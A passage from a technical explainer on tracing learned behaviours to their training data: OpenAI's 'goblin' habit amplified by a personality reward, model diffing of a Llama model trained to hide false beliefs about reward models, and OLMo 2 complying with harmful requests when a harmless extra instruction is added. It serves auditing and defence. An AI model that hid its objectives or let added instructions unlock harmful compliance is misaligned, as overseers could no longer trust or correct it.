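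With GPT-5.4, a few months later, the increase was larger, and OpenAI split the mentions by user setting. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", added a system prompt that asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. The ratio of mention rates is therefore

(66.7/2.5) / (33.3/97.5) ≈ 78

Goblin mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in other responses. OpenAI would have expected a more even spread if the habit had come from a general internet trend.

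OpenAI suspected that the training for this personality was amplifying the habit. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the scores of reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

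This did not explain the mentions of goblins in ordinary conversations, because the reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the mentions appeared during training, with and without the prompt. The rate rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the rate rose from 2% to 6% of answers with the prompt, it might have risen from 0.03% to 0.09% without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

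Self-training may then have strengthened the habit. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours playful answers, some of those answers mention goblins, and the model's rollouts are used for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the next model more likely to mention goblins. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

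OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to GPT-5.5's prompt in Codex to suppress these mentions, which changes the output without changing the model's parameters.

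### What OpenAI measured and what it inferred

The account supports some of its claims with direct measurements. Others are explanations that fit those measurements.

| Claim | Evidence | What would test it further |
|---|---|---|
| Goblin mentions were concentrated in Nerdy responses | Measured in ChatGPT responses | Running the same prompts with and without the Nerdy setting |
| The Nerdy reward favoured creature words | Measured as higher scores in 76.2% of datasets | Replacing only the creature word and scoring the answer again |
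| The reward caused the rise under the Nerdy prompt | Inferred from the higher scores | Repeating the training without this reward |
| The habit spread from Nerdy training to other responses | Inferred from the parallel rise | Checking whether the rise without the prompt also disappears in that repeated run |
| Reused rollouts strengthened the habit | Inferred from creature words in the fine-tuning data | Repeating the fine-tuning without those examples |

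The ratio of 78 combines several effects. The Nerdy prompt encouraged playful language, and people who choose such a setting may ask different questions. If, when OpenAI retired the setting, the rate among these users had fallen to everyone else's, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%. A drop of that size would confirm that the setting mattered, but would not separate the effect of its prompt from that of its reward.

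The reward favoured creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. This percentage differs from *w*, the probability that the reward prefers such an answer in a direct comparison, so we can't use it to predict how quickly the habit should have grown. OpenAI gives neither the size of the preference nor the number of datasets. The smallest number that produces this percentage is 21, with 16 favouring creature words. Tossing 21 coins would give 16 or more heads about 1% of the time, so the result is unlikely to be chance. But the evidence is somewhat weaker than this suggests, because OpenAI picked out the signal after looking at the results, and datasets from one training programme may resemble one another.

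The parallel rise would be expected if the habit had spread from the Nerdy training, but a second cause that affected all responses, such as fine-tuning data full of goblins, could also produce it. GPT-5.5 doesn't settle the matter, because it could have acquired the habit from the reward, from older models' rollouts or from both. OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the reward. It removed the reward and filtered the data for the same future models, so fewer goblins in those models would not show which measure worked.

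OpenAI's explanation is still very plausible, since the reward favoured the words and applied in the setting where they were most common. The part about self-training is less certain, because OpenAI does not say which models wrote the creature examples in GPT-5.5's data, or whether the Nerdy reward had ever scored them. Provenance records for those examples could show how many came from earlier rounds.

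### Comparing the internals of two versions

The goblin investigation depended on someone noticing a word. Model diffing compares two versions of a model directly, and it can suggest what changed before anyone has seen a failure. The simplest form compares output scores. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run the old and new versions on the same ordinary web texts and subtract the scores, called logits, that they give to each possible next token:

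difference = logit in the new version − logit in the old version

One suggested method uses the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts. At each position, the program records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then lists the tokens it recorded most often. Fine-tuning a model on documents about cakes may raise the score of "cake" even in a text about something else, though not enough for the word to appear in the output.

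Kocher and colleagues tested this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. The list contained tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. "Chocolate" came eighth, matching a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes, and "Kotlin", a programming language, came fifth. The list gives only topics, so an auditor who sees "Kotlin" still has to discover that the belief concerns one particular way of writing Kotlin code. The choice of texts also affects which tokens appear. Tokens for colours, which related to a belief about answers in Spanish, appeared with Spanish or multilingual texts.

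Another approach gives the two models a shared dictionary of features. Attribution graphs split one model's activity into features, and a crosscoder does something similar for two models at once. For a given text, it combines the internal vectors *a* of both models into a single list of feature activities *f*, as in this formula adapted from *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026):

*f* = *g*(*W*_old *a*_old + *W*_new *a*_new + *b*)

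The matrices *W* and the constants *b* are learned, and *g* is a simple function that keeps most features inactive. Each feature *i* also has two output vectors, *d*_old,*i* and *d*_new,*i*, which the crosscoder uses to rebuild the internal vectors of the two models. Training reduces the error of this reconstruction plus a penalty:

penalty = λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ (‖*d*_old,*i*‖ + ‖*d*_new,*i*‖)

λ sets the strength of the penalty. If only the new model uses a feature, the crosscoder can lower the penalty by shrinking *d*_old,*i* towards zero at little cost in accuracy. The investigator then looks for features with a long vector for the new model and a very short one for the old. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) goes further and reserves some features for each model from the start.

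*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) compared a small Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning taught it to call external tools. Amplifying one feature reserved for the trained model raised the share of answers that named a suitable tool by 65 percentage points (95% interval 48 to 82). This is good evidence that the feature affects tool use, but the researchers already knew which behaviour to look for and had ranked the features by how strongly each responded to texts about tools.

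The separation between the models was also incomplete. When Shportko and colleagues replaced the untrained model's internal vectors with the crosscoder's reconstructions, the model named a suitable tool 6.8% of the time on average, up from zero, so part of the skill was in the shared features. The same replacement raised the trained model's score from 19% to 50.1%, which means the crosscoder changed the behaviour it was supposed to describe.

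Crosscoders can also help show when a change happened. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trains them on two or three checkpoints from one training run. In a Pythia model, a feature for the word "woman" had 55% of its total effect at the first of three checkpoints, 10% at the second and 34% at the third. The feature may have lost and regained importance, but three checkpoints are too few to show how its importance changed between them.

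*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) says that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to recover subtle changes and proposes a version for this purpose. It also cites growing evidence that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities a model already has. Earlier models could already use the word "goblin", so GPT-5.1 did not need a new feature to mention goblins, and a search for features found only in the new model might have missed the change.

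### Why planted changes are easier to find

Researchers usually test these methods on models in which they have planted a change, so that they know the right answer. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) show in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this can make the methods look better than they are. They studied 33 such models, including some trained on false facts about baking or on risky financial advice. For each one, they averaged the difference between the fine-tuned model's internal vectors and the original's, using a middle layer and the first five tokens of 10,000 random texts.

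These averages revealed a lot about the training, even though the texts were unrelated to it. When the researchers added the difference to the model's internal vectors as it wrote, the model produced text similar to its training data. They then gave the results to an AI agent to work out what each model had learned. The agent identified the broad subject for 91% of the models when it had the differences and could ask the models five questions, compared with 39% when it could ask 50 questions but didn't have the differences. Other researchers use activation differences to rank individual training examples.

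The traces were so clear because all the examples for a planted change share a topic. A model that trains only on documents about cake can lower its loss by representing "cake" all the time. To test this explanation, Minder and colleagues removed the constant difference from three fine-tuned models. All three got worse at predicting their training documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the models had overfitted to the topic.

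Adding unrelated text to the training mostly removed the traces. One unrelated document for every ten about the planted facts weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts, the agents no longer reliably identified the subject. In some cases, the model also learned the planted facts less well, so the traces may have faded partly because the training changed the model less, and not only because the change was better hidden. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none. A method that finds planted cake facts in nearly every test may therefore find nothing after a normal training run.

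Kocher and colleagues found that output scores worked better than activation differences at every mixture they tried, up to two unrelated documents for each relevant one. This is encouraging for habits like the goblins, which arose amid training on many other tasks, but the changes they tested were planted. They recommend their method as a first pass that suggests what to investigate. If it had been run on GPT-5.1 and the release before it, it might have listed raccoons and pigeons along with the goblins, without anyone thinking of those words first.

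## Finding which training examples taught the behaviour

Dates and reward scores narrow the search, but they can still leave thousands of training examples that might have caused the behaviour. Data attribution can rank these examples. The standard methods assume a fixed training set, which suits a single round of self-training once the model has written the data for that round. Across several rounds, removing an early example would also change the data the model wrote later, so the calculation needs an extra term for that change.

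### The leave-one-out effect

The leave-one-out effect of an example *z* is the change in the loss when training runs again without it:

effect of *z* = *L*(*z*_test, θ₋z) − *L*(*z*_test, θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters after normal training, θ₋z for the parameters after training without *z*, and *L* for the loss. *z*_test is the input together with the output to be explained. For an error, that output is the model's wrong answer, so a positive effect means that removing *z* from training makes the wrong answer less likely.

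Measuring this for all 10,000 of the sky classifier's labelled photographs takes 10,000 extra training runs. If each run takes an hour, one machine would need almost 14 months. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, call the computation demanding even for about 100 examples. One example also usually has a tiny effect, so the investigator has to use the same random seed and data order for each run, or average over many runs.

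Even an exact measurement of one example's effect can mislead when the training set contains near copies of it, as Pruthi, Liu and colleagues point out in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020). Suppose one camera photographed the same thin cloud 20 times and all 20 pictures are labelled "clear". If one is removed, the other 19 still teach the same mistake, so each picture has an effect near zero although together they cause the error. This is a serious problem for self-training, where a model often assigns the same wrong label many times.

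### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. They adapted a method that statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s for much smaller models. The derivation starts from a fully trained model and has five steps:

1. Give example *z* a small extra weight ε in the training loss, which is the average over all *n* examples.
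2. Before this change, the gradient of the average loss was zero, because training had reached the minimum. The extra weight adds ε*g* to it, where *g* is the gradient of the loss on *z*.
3. The parameters now move by some amount Δ until the gradient is zero again. Near the minimum, a move of Δ changes the gradient by *H*Δ, so *H*Δ + ε*g* = 0 and Δ = −ε*H*⁻¹*g*.
4. Removing *z* takes away its weight of 1/*n*, so ε = −1/*n* and Δ = *H*⁻¹*g*/*n*.
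5. Multiplying Δ by the gradient of the loss on *z*_test gives the change in that loss.

The result is

effect of *z* ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*L*(*z*_test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here, ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss, and *H*⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian *H*, a table of how much each entry in the gradient changes when each parameter changes. When the entries in *H* are large, the loss on the training data rises steeply as the parameters move, so the other examples keep the parameters near their current values and removing *z* has little effect.

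The estimate can be checked on a model whose single parameter is the number it predicts every time. The training examples are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss is half the squared difference. Training sets the parameter to the average, 4. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the example 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula gives a change of −6/4 = −1.5 in the parameter when this example is removed. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives 2, a change of −2. The estimate is too small because the formula is accurate only for small changes to the data, and this one removes a quarter of it. With 1,000 examples, the estimate would fall short by 0.1%.

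The Hessian of a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries, so inverting it directly is infeasible. Koh and Liang instead approximate the product of *H*⁻¹ and the gradient for *z*_test without writing out the Hessian. They compute this product once per failure, and then each training example requires one gradient and one multiplication.

The researchers tested the method by planting an error in hospital data. Their training set of 20,000 diabetic patients included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. They deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, which left three readmissions among four children, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. Its parameters did not show why, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one for being a child. But in the influence scores for a randomly chosen child that the model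 got wrong, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

That model was a logistic regression, for which the theory holds. The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum and that the loss is strictly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction. Neural networks usually satisfy neither condition. Koh and Liang also tried a small image network with 2,616 parameters that had not fully converged, and the predicted and actual effects of the 100 most influential examples had a correlation of 0.86. This is encouraging but not a full test, because they measured the actual effects by continuing to train the existing network without each example rather than retraining from scratch.

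The formula is also less reliable for groups of examples. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, explain that removing many examples can move the parameters too far for the estimate to hold. They add a correction for interactions between examples, which improved the estimates for linear models. An investigator who suspects a hundred mislabelled clouds should therefore not just add up a hundred separate scores.

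If a few correct labels are available, the investigator can search directly for a group of wrong labels. Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, look for the smallest set of label changes that would make the retrained model's predictions match a few expert-checked labels. The expert then inspects the proposed changes. Unlike a search for outliers, this method can find errors that are consistent with each other, such as thin clouds that one volunteer always labelled clear. But it needs a strongly convex training objective, which rules out ordinary neural networks.

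### Adding up gradients over checkpoints

Pruthi and colleagues avoid the Hessian with a method called TracIn. They ask how much the loss on *z*_test fell each time the training run used *z*. A gradient step on *z* changes the parameters by −η∇*L*(*z*), where η is the learning rate, the number that sets the size of the step. For a small step, the loss on *z*_test then falls by about

η ∇*L*(*z*_test)·∇*L*(*z*)

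If the two gradients are (2, 1) and (3, −1), their dot product is 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5, and with a learning rate of 0.01 the loss on *z*_test falls by about 0.05. A negative dot product means the step on *z* made the output in *z*_test less likely.

TracIn adds up these amounts over all the steps that used *z*, divided by the batch size if each step used several examples. Repeating this for every step of a long run is impractical, so the usual version works with saved checkpoints:

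TracIn(*z*, *z*_test) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇*L*(*z*, θᵢ)·∇*L*(*z*_test, θᵢ)

θᵢ are the parameters at checkpoint *i*, and ηᵢ is the learning rate around that time. The formula assumes that the run used each example once between neighbouring checkpoints.

The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains that TracIn keeps the training set fixed and follows how the model changed over time. Unlike the leave-one-out effect, TracIn doesn't estimate what would have happened without *z*. This is an advantage with near copies, because TracIn credits each of the 20 cloud pictures for the steps in which training used it.

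To test TracIn, Pruthi and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, to the most plausible wrong class. They then ranked the pictures by how much training on each one influenced the model's loss on that same picture. Mislabelled pictures should rank high because the other pictures do little to teach the model their wrong labels. The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, while the first 20% ranked by influence functions contained less than half. Both methods used only the last layer of the network. The test measures whether TracIn finds odd labels, which is easier than finding the cause of a particular failure.

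The choice of checkpoints affects which examples rank highest. The top of the ranking contained more mislabelled deer and frogs at the 30th checkpoint and more trucks at the 150th, probably because the network learned these classes at different times. Checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling quickly were the most informative, since gradients are small once the loss levels off. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. According to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024), a few outliers with very large gradients also get scores that are too high. Comparing only the directions of the gradients avoids this.

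### Following a change through later training

TracIn measures an example's effect at the training step that uses it, but not how later training changes that effect. Hara and colleagues account for later training by comparing two runs that start from the same parameters and use the same batches in the same order, except that the second run leaves out *z* at step *s*.

1. After step *s*, the parameters of the two runs differ by δ = (η/*b*)∇*L*(*z*), where *b* is the batch size.
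2. At the next step, each run subtracts its own gradient. Because the parameters differ by δ, the gradients differ by about *H*δ, so the new difference is δ − η*H*δ, or (*I* − η*H*)δ. *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged.
3. Every later step multiplies the difference by another factor of this kind.

If training ends after step *T* − 1 with parameters θ_T, the effect on the output being explained is

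effect of *z* ≈ (η_s/*b*) ∇*L*(*z*_test, θ_T)ᵀ (*I* − η_{T−1}*H*_{T−1}) … (*I* − η_{s+1}*H*_{s+1}) ∇*L*(*z*, θ_s)

Read from right to left, the formula starts with the change that *z* made to the parameters, carries it through each later step and measures its remaining effect on the output at the end of training. Each *H* is the Hessian for that step's batch. If training uses *z* several times, the investigator adds up the results. Replacing every factor with *I* gives something close to TracIn. If the model is instead at a minimum and training keeps reusing *z*, the products add up to *H*⁻¹, as in an influence function.

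With a single parameter, the factors are ordinary numbers. The table shows how much of an initial difference of 1 remains if η*H* is the same at every step.

| η*H* | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.01 | 1.10 | 2.70 | about 21,000 |

Later training gradually erases the difference an example makes to the weights in directions where the loss curves upwards. It amplifies the difference in directions where the loss curves downwards, so an example from early in a run can matter far more than TracIn suggests. A large network has both kinds of direction, and they change during training.

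Small errors multiply in the same way. If the true factor is 0.990 and the estimate is 0.991, the result is 11% too large after 100 steps and 2.7 times the true value after 1,000. Hara and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error for neural networks, but the bound grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps. Their method also needs the parameters from every step, as well as the learning rates and the contents of each batch. For a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, the parameters take up 14 gigabytes per step, and few developers would keep them all.

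### How accurate the trajectory formula is

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, checked the formula against real retraining. For a sample of training examples, they left out each one at a single step, repeated the rest of the run and measured the change in the loss on held-back examples. They divide the errors in the formula into three kinds:

- Configuration errors occur when the formula assumes a different training procedure from the one that ran.
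- Algorithm errors come from the approximation in each factor, which treats a curved change as a straight line.
- System errors, such as rounding differences between runs, also affect real retraining. In these experiments they were relatively small.

The most important configuration error concerned the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. The formula above assumes stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which subtracts the gradient times the learning rate. But developers train most current models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient and uses both to set the size of the step. Leaving out one example therefore changes these averages as well as the parameters, and the averages affect later steps. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula that tracks the parameters and both averages, which requires about three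 times as much computation.

The table compares both versions by rank correlation with the true effects. The researchers trained all the models with AdamW, and the rows show the highest and lowest learning rates in their main comparison.

| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST digits | 10⁻³ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small network, MNIST digits | 10⁻⁵ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
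| Convolutional network, MNIST digits | 10⁻³ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST digits | 10⁻⁵ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Using the right optimiser helped in every case, but the learning rate mattered at least as much for several models. If the scores and the true effects roughly follow a normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.205 means that the formula puts two random examples in the right order about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A correlation of 0.786 raises this to about 80%. For Llama, the formula orders 59% of pairs correctly at the highest learning rate and 74% at the lowest.

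A higher learning rate makes each step larger, so the straight-line approximation is worse at every step, and the errors accumulate over the remaining steps. On the MNIST networks, the AdamW formula ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested when the examples were used just before the end of training, but the ranking got worse for examples used earlier.

This makes it hard to trace a cause far back in training, because the test runs were short. The small networks trained for about 80 steps and Llama for 64, while real training runs often take thousands. Lowering the learning rate doesn't easily solve the problem. AdamW moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so in 80 steps at 10⁻⁵ a parameter moves by about 0.0008 at most, and the network can hardly have learned much. Learning as much at this rate takes more steps, and the error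 accumulates again over those steps.

A better approach is to shorten the period the formula covers. If the checkpoint search shows that the behaviour appeared between checkpoints 40 and 41, the investigator can explain checkpoint 41's output instead of the finished model's. The scores then show which examples first taught the behaviour, but not which later examples maintained it. Deng and colleagues' experiments on choosing training data suggest how short the period may need to be. For the small MNIST network, looking 5 steps ahead worked best at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 steps at 10⁻³, and 25 steps, the longest they tried, at 10⁻⁴.

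They also derived an estimate of the error for each example that needs no retraining. On the MNIST networks, its rank correlation with the actual error was 0.83 to 0.89, so an investigator could use it to decide which scores to distrust. None of the experiments used a model larger than Llama 3.2-1B or included reinforcement learning, which is common in self-training.

### Tracing a behaviour in OLMo 2

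Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, traced a behaviour that nobody had planted and tested their answer by retraining. They studied OLMo 2 7B, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the model's training data and intermediate checkpoints. After ordinary fine-tuning, the institute had trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one.

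Other models had written and graded all 378,341 pairs. For each prompt, the developer sampled responses from a pool of 20 language models, and GPT-4o scored them. The developer used the highest-scoring response as the accepted one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest.

After this training, adding a harmless, unrelated instruction to a prompt sometimes made the model comply with a request it should have refused. On 120 such prompts, it complied 7.63% of the time. The checkpoint from before DPO almost never did, and both checkpoints rarely complied without the extra instruction. Standard safety tests usually leave out such instructions, so they would have missed the behaviour.

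The researchers found the problem without knowing what to look for. They compared random user prompts with random training pairs by the method below, then grouped prompts and pairs with similar results. One group showed that the model had learned to use more bold text, and another that it gave longer replies to short greetings. A third showed that the model had started to comply with harmful requests, and in the matching training pairs a compliant response was preferred to a refusal. A person still had to read the groups and recognise the problem.

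To rank all the training pairs, Xiao and Aranguri followed these steps:

1. They collected 150 prompts for which only the later checkpoint complied, and only with the extra instruction.
2. They ran the earlier checkpoint on each prompt followed by a compliant response, and again on the prompt followed by a refusal. They averaged the internal vectors over each response and subtracted the average for the refusal from the average for compliance.
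3. They averaged the 150 differences to get one vector, *v*, for the behaviour.
4. For each training pair, they calculated the accepted response's average minus the rejected one's, which gave a vector *d*.
5. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity of the two vectors.

score = *v*·*d* / (‖*v*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The formula divides by the vectors' lengths, so a pair cannot rank highly just because its vector is long, as outliers can in TracIn. As a check, the researchers added twice the behaviour vector to the earlier checkpoint's internal vectors. This raised the model's compliance with requests that had an extra instruction from zero to 29% and had little effect on requests without one.

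They then removed the highest-ranked pairs and repeated the DPO training from the earlier checkpoint. In other runs, they switched the labels of these pairs so that the refusal became the preferred response. They compared their ranking with a random one, with a gradient method similar to TracIn, and with a model judge that rated how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one. The table shows how often the retrained models complied, in percent.

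| Ranking | Removed 3,000 | Removed 12,000 | Removed 30,000 | Switched 3,000 | Switched 12,000 | Switched 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| Gradients | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Internal vectors | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Model judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs that ranked highest by internal vectors reduced the rate from 7.63% to 2.86%, and switching them reduced it to 1.66%. Removing 30,000 random pairs hardly changed it. This is strong evidence that the high-ranked pairs taught the behaviour. Removing the model judge's top 3,000 pairs, less than 1% of the data, cut the rate by more than half.

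Removing random examples gave results from 6.67% to 8.18%, so two retrained models can differ by more than a percentage point by chance. The best result from removal with internal vectors (2.86%) is therefore not clearly better than the best with gradients (3.10%), which took fewer removals. Switching random labels reduced the rate to about 5%, so part of the improvement from switching did not come from the ranking.

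The gradient method did much worse with 30,000 removals than with 12,000. Xiao and Aranguri suspect that gradients become noisy when used to compare very different examples, while the directions of internal vectors remain meaningful, but they did not test this. They also used a less compute-intensive form of the gradient method, which trained a small add-on to the model on 5% of the data, so a full version might do better.

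Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with internal vectors, $320 with gradients and $500 with the model judge. These figures exclude preparation. To find the 150 prompts that the vector and gradient methods used, the researchers generated 8,000 candidates and sampled each one 100 times, with and without the extra instruction, from both checkpoints. A model then had to rate 3.2 million responses, about four times as many as the training pairs contain. The judge needed only a short description of what to look for, so it may well be the cheapest option overall for a single behaviour that is easy to describe.

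Removing pairs left the model's scores on maths problems and instruction-following roughly unchanged, although the model refused slightly more harmless requests. Switching 30,000 labels, however, lowered the maths score from 72.5% to about 68%.

Since the data recorded which model wrote each response, the researchers could also trace the behaviour to particular models. An average model would have 0.8% of its accepted responses among the top 3,000, but InternLM-2.5-20B had 1.87%. Removing every pair with a response from the four most over-represented models lowered the compliance rate to 2.33%. Doing the same with a slightly different four, chosen by a variant of the ranking, lowered it to 1.17%. But each removal took out about a quarter of the data or more, and there was no random removal of the same size for comparison. In self-training, the equivalent would be to remove everything that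 one checkpoint wrote, which requires provenance records.

The researchers used retraining to test only this behaviour in one model, because few developers publish the data and checkpoints that retraining requires. The larger OLMo 2 32B showed the same behaviour, and the unsupervised search found a related one in OLMo 3, but the researchers did not trace either by retraining. The ranking also relies on a behaviour corresponding roughly to a single direction in the model's internal vectors. Tracing was probably easier here because the responsible pairs visibly contained the behaviour, which is not true of every learned assumption.

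### Why removing the top-ranked documents can fail

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, point out that removing an example, giving it slightly less weight and replacing a whole part of the data are different changes, so an estimate for one doesn't justify a claim about another. They also argue that a successful change doesn't prove the explanation behind it. In the OLMo 2 case, retraining showed that the removed pairs as a group taught the behaviour, but not that each pair contributed or that Xiao and Aranguri's reading of them was right.

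Matlin and colleagues describe a case in which the same approach mostly failed. Researchers traced toxic language in a small model to the documents with the highest influence scores. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) by 21%.

The documents were too large a unit because their scores combined the effects of toxic passages with those of common function words and of odd single words in harmless text. When the researchers subtracted the influence on non-toxic text and discouraged the model from learning the worst 2% of tokens, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10 in models with up to a billion parameters. They tested this only on the text they chose the tokens from, so it may not work as well on new data. If removing the top-ranked documents fails, an investigator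 can still rank passages or single tokens before giving up the diagnosis.

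## Tracing influence when the model makes its own training data

Data attribution methods that assume a fixed training set miss part of an example's influence in self-training. Suppose a developer deletes one photograph of thin cloud labelled "clear" from the sky classifier's first round. The resulting model is slightly different, so it labels a few of the next round's photographs differently, and the round after that trains on those labels.

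A rollout in reinforcement learning affects training in two ways. The optimisation effect is the change its gradient step makes to the parameters, which later steps shrink or amplify. The sampling effect occurs because the changed model generates different rollouts, which later rounds train on.

The sampling effect can reshape a dataset within a few rounds. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025) examines models that answer questions about pictures and train on their own answers. The original questions were spread evenly over five difficulty levels. In the data the models wrote, the easiest level made up 51.1% and the hardest was nearly absent.

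### Attribution within one round

*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the sampling effect by studying one round of reinforcement learning at a time. In each round, the model, called a policy, first acts in its environment and fills a buffer with records. Each record contains a situation, the action the policy took and an advantage, which estimates how much better the action was than the policy's usual behaviour in that situation. Training then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The researchers used PPO, a popular algorithm that also limits how much the policy can change in one round.

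The buffer doesn't change within a round, so TracIn works as it does on any fixed dataset:

influence of record *z* = Σⱼ ∇*f*(θⱼ)·∇*L*(*z*, θⱼ)

The sum covers the steps *j* that used *z*, *L* is the objective that PPO maximises, and *f* is the quantity the investigator wants to explain. To explain a particular action, *f* is the log-probability of that action in that situation. To find records that help or harm learning in general, *f* is the average of log-probability times advantage over a set of reference records. The researchers' reference set was the same buffer, so they needed no extra data.

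The most harmful records usually had a wrong advantage. In FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid of ice with holes, they included bad moves with a positive advantage and good moves with a negative one. Hu and colleagues checked the advantages by playing the game many times from the same position after the same move and averaging the results. Many of the harmful records had an advantage with the wrong sign, so the fault was in the score rather than the action.

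They also followed a simulated driver as it learned to slow down behind another car. In early rounds, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, regardless of traffic. In later rounds, the most influential records came from similar situations, with a car close ahead. Once the driver had learned the habit, the influence scores fell to nearly zero and the ranking was mostly noise. An investigator who examines only the last rounds before a release may get a meaningless ranking, even when earlier rounds would have explained the habit well.

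Removing the harmful records and repeating the round consistently improved the agents. When the researchers did this in every round, the agents needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match ordinary training. Removing a similar share of records at random made the agents worse than those trained the ordinary way.

Other researchers have applied the same idea to language models. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, kept a solution only if its gradient pointed in roughly the same direction as the gradient for solutions that people preferred. On a set of school maths problems, one of their models reached 68.4% exact-match accuracy this way, compared with 62.0% for ordinary PPO. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) scores prompts instead of solutions, to choose which prompts to train on.

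Hu and colleagues did not trace the effects of records into later rounds because the policy picks its actions at random, and a random pick has no gradient. They expected ignoring these effects to cause errors that might grow exponentially from round to round. They also say their scores lack a clear counterfactual meaning, so a negative score does not show what would have happened without the record.

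### Following an influence into later rounds

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, found a way to include later rounds. The team shares several members with the earlier one. They define the effect of a record *z* as the change in *f* when training runs again without *z* at one step and the changed policy generates all later rollouts anew. Their formula, also called RL-IF, estimates this effect without retraining. It extends the trajectory formula for fixed datasets:

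1. The buffer stays the same for the rest of the round, so leaving out *z* works as in that formula, with the same η, *b* and *H*. It shifts the parameters by Δ = (η/*b*)∇ℓ(*z*), where ℓ is the loss, and each later step multiplies the shift by *A* = *I* − η*H*.
2. At the start of the next round, the shifted policy writes each rollout *x* with a slightly different probability. The relative change is ∇log *P*(*x*)·Δ. If this is 0.02, *x* turns up 2% more often.
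3. A rollout that turns up 2% more often contributes 2% more to the average gradient. Adding up these contributions over a batch gives a second shift, *B*Δ₀, where Δ₀ is the shift at the start of the round.

From the second round on, each step therefore updates the shift by

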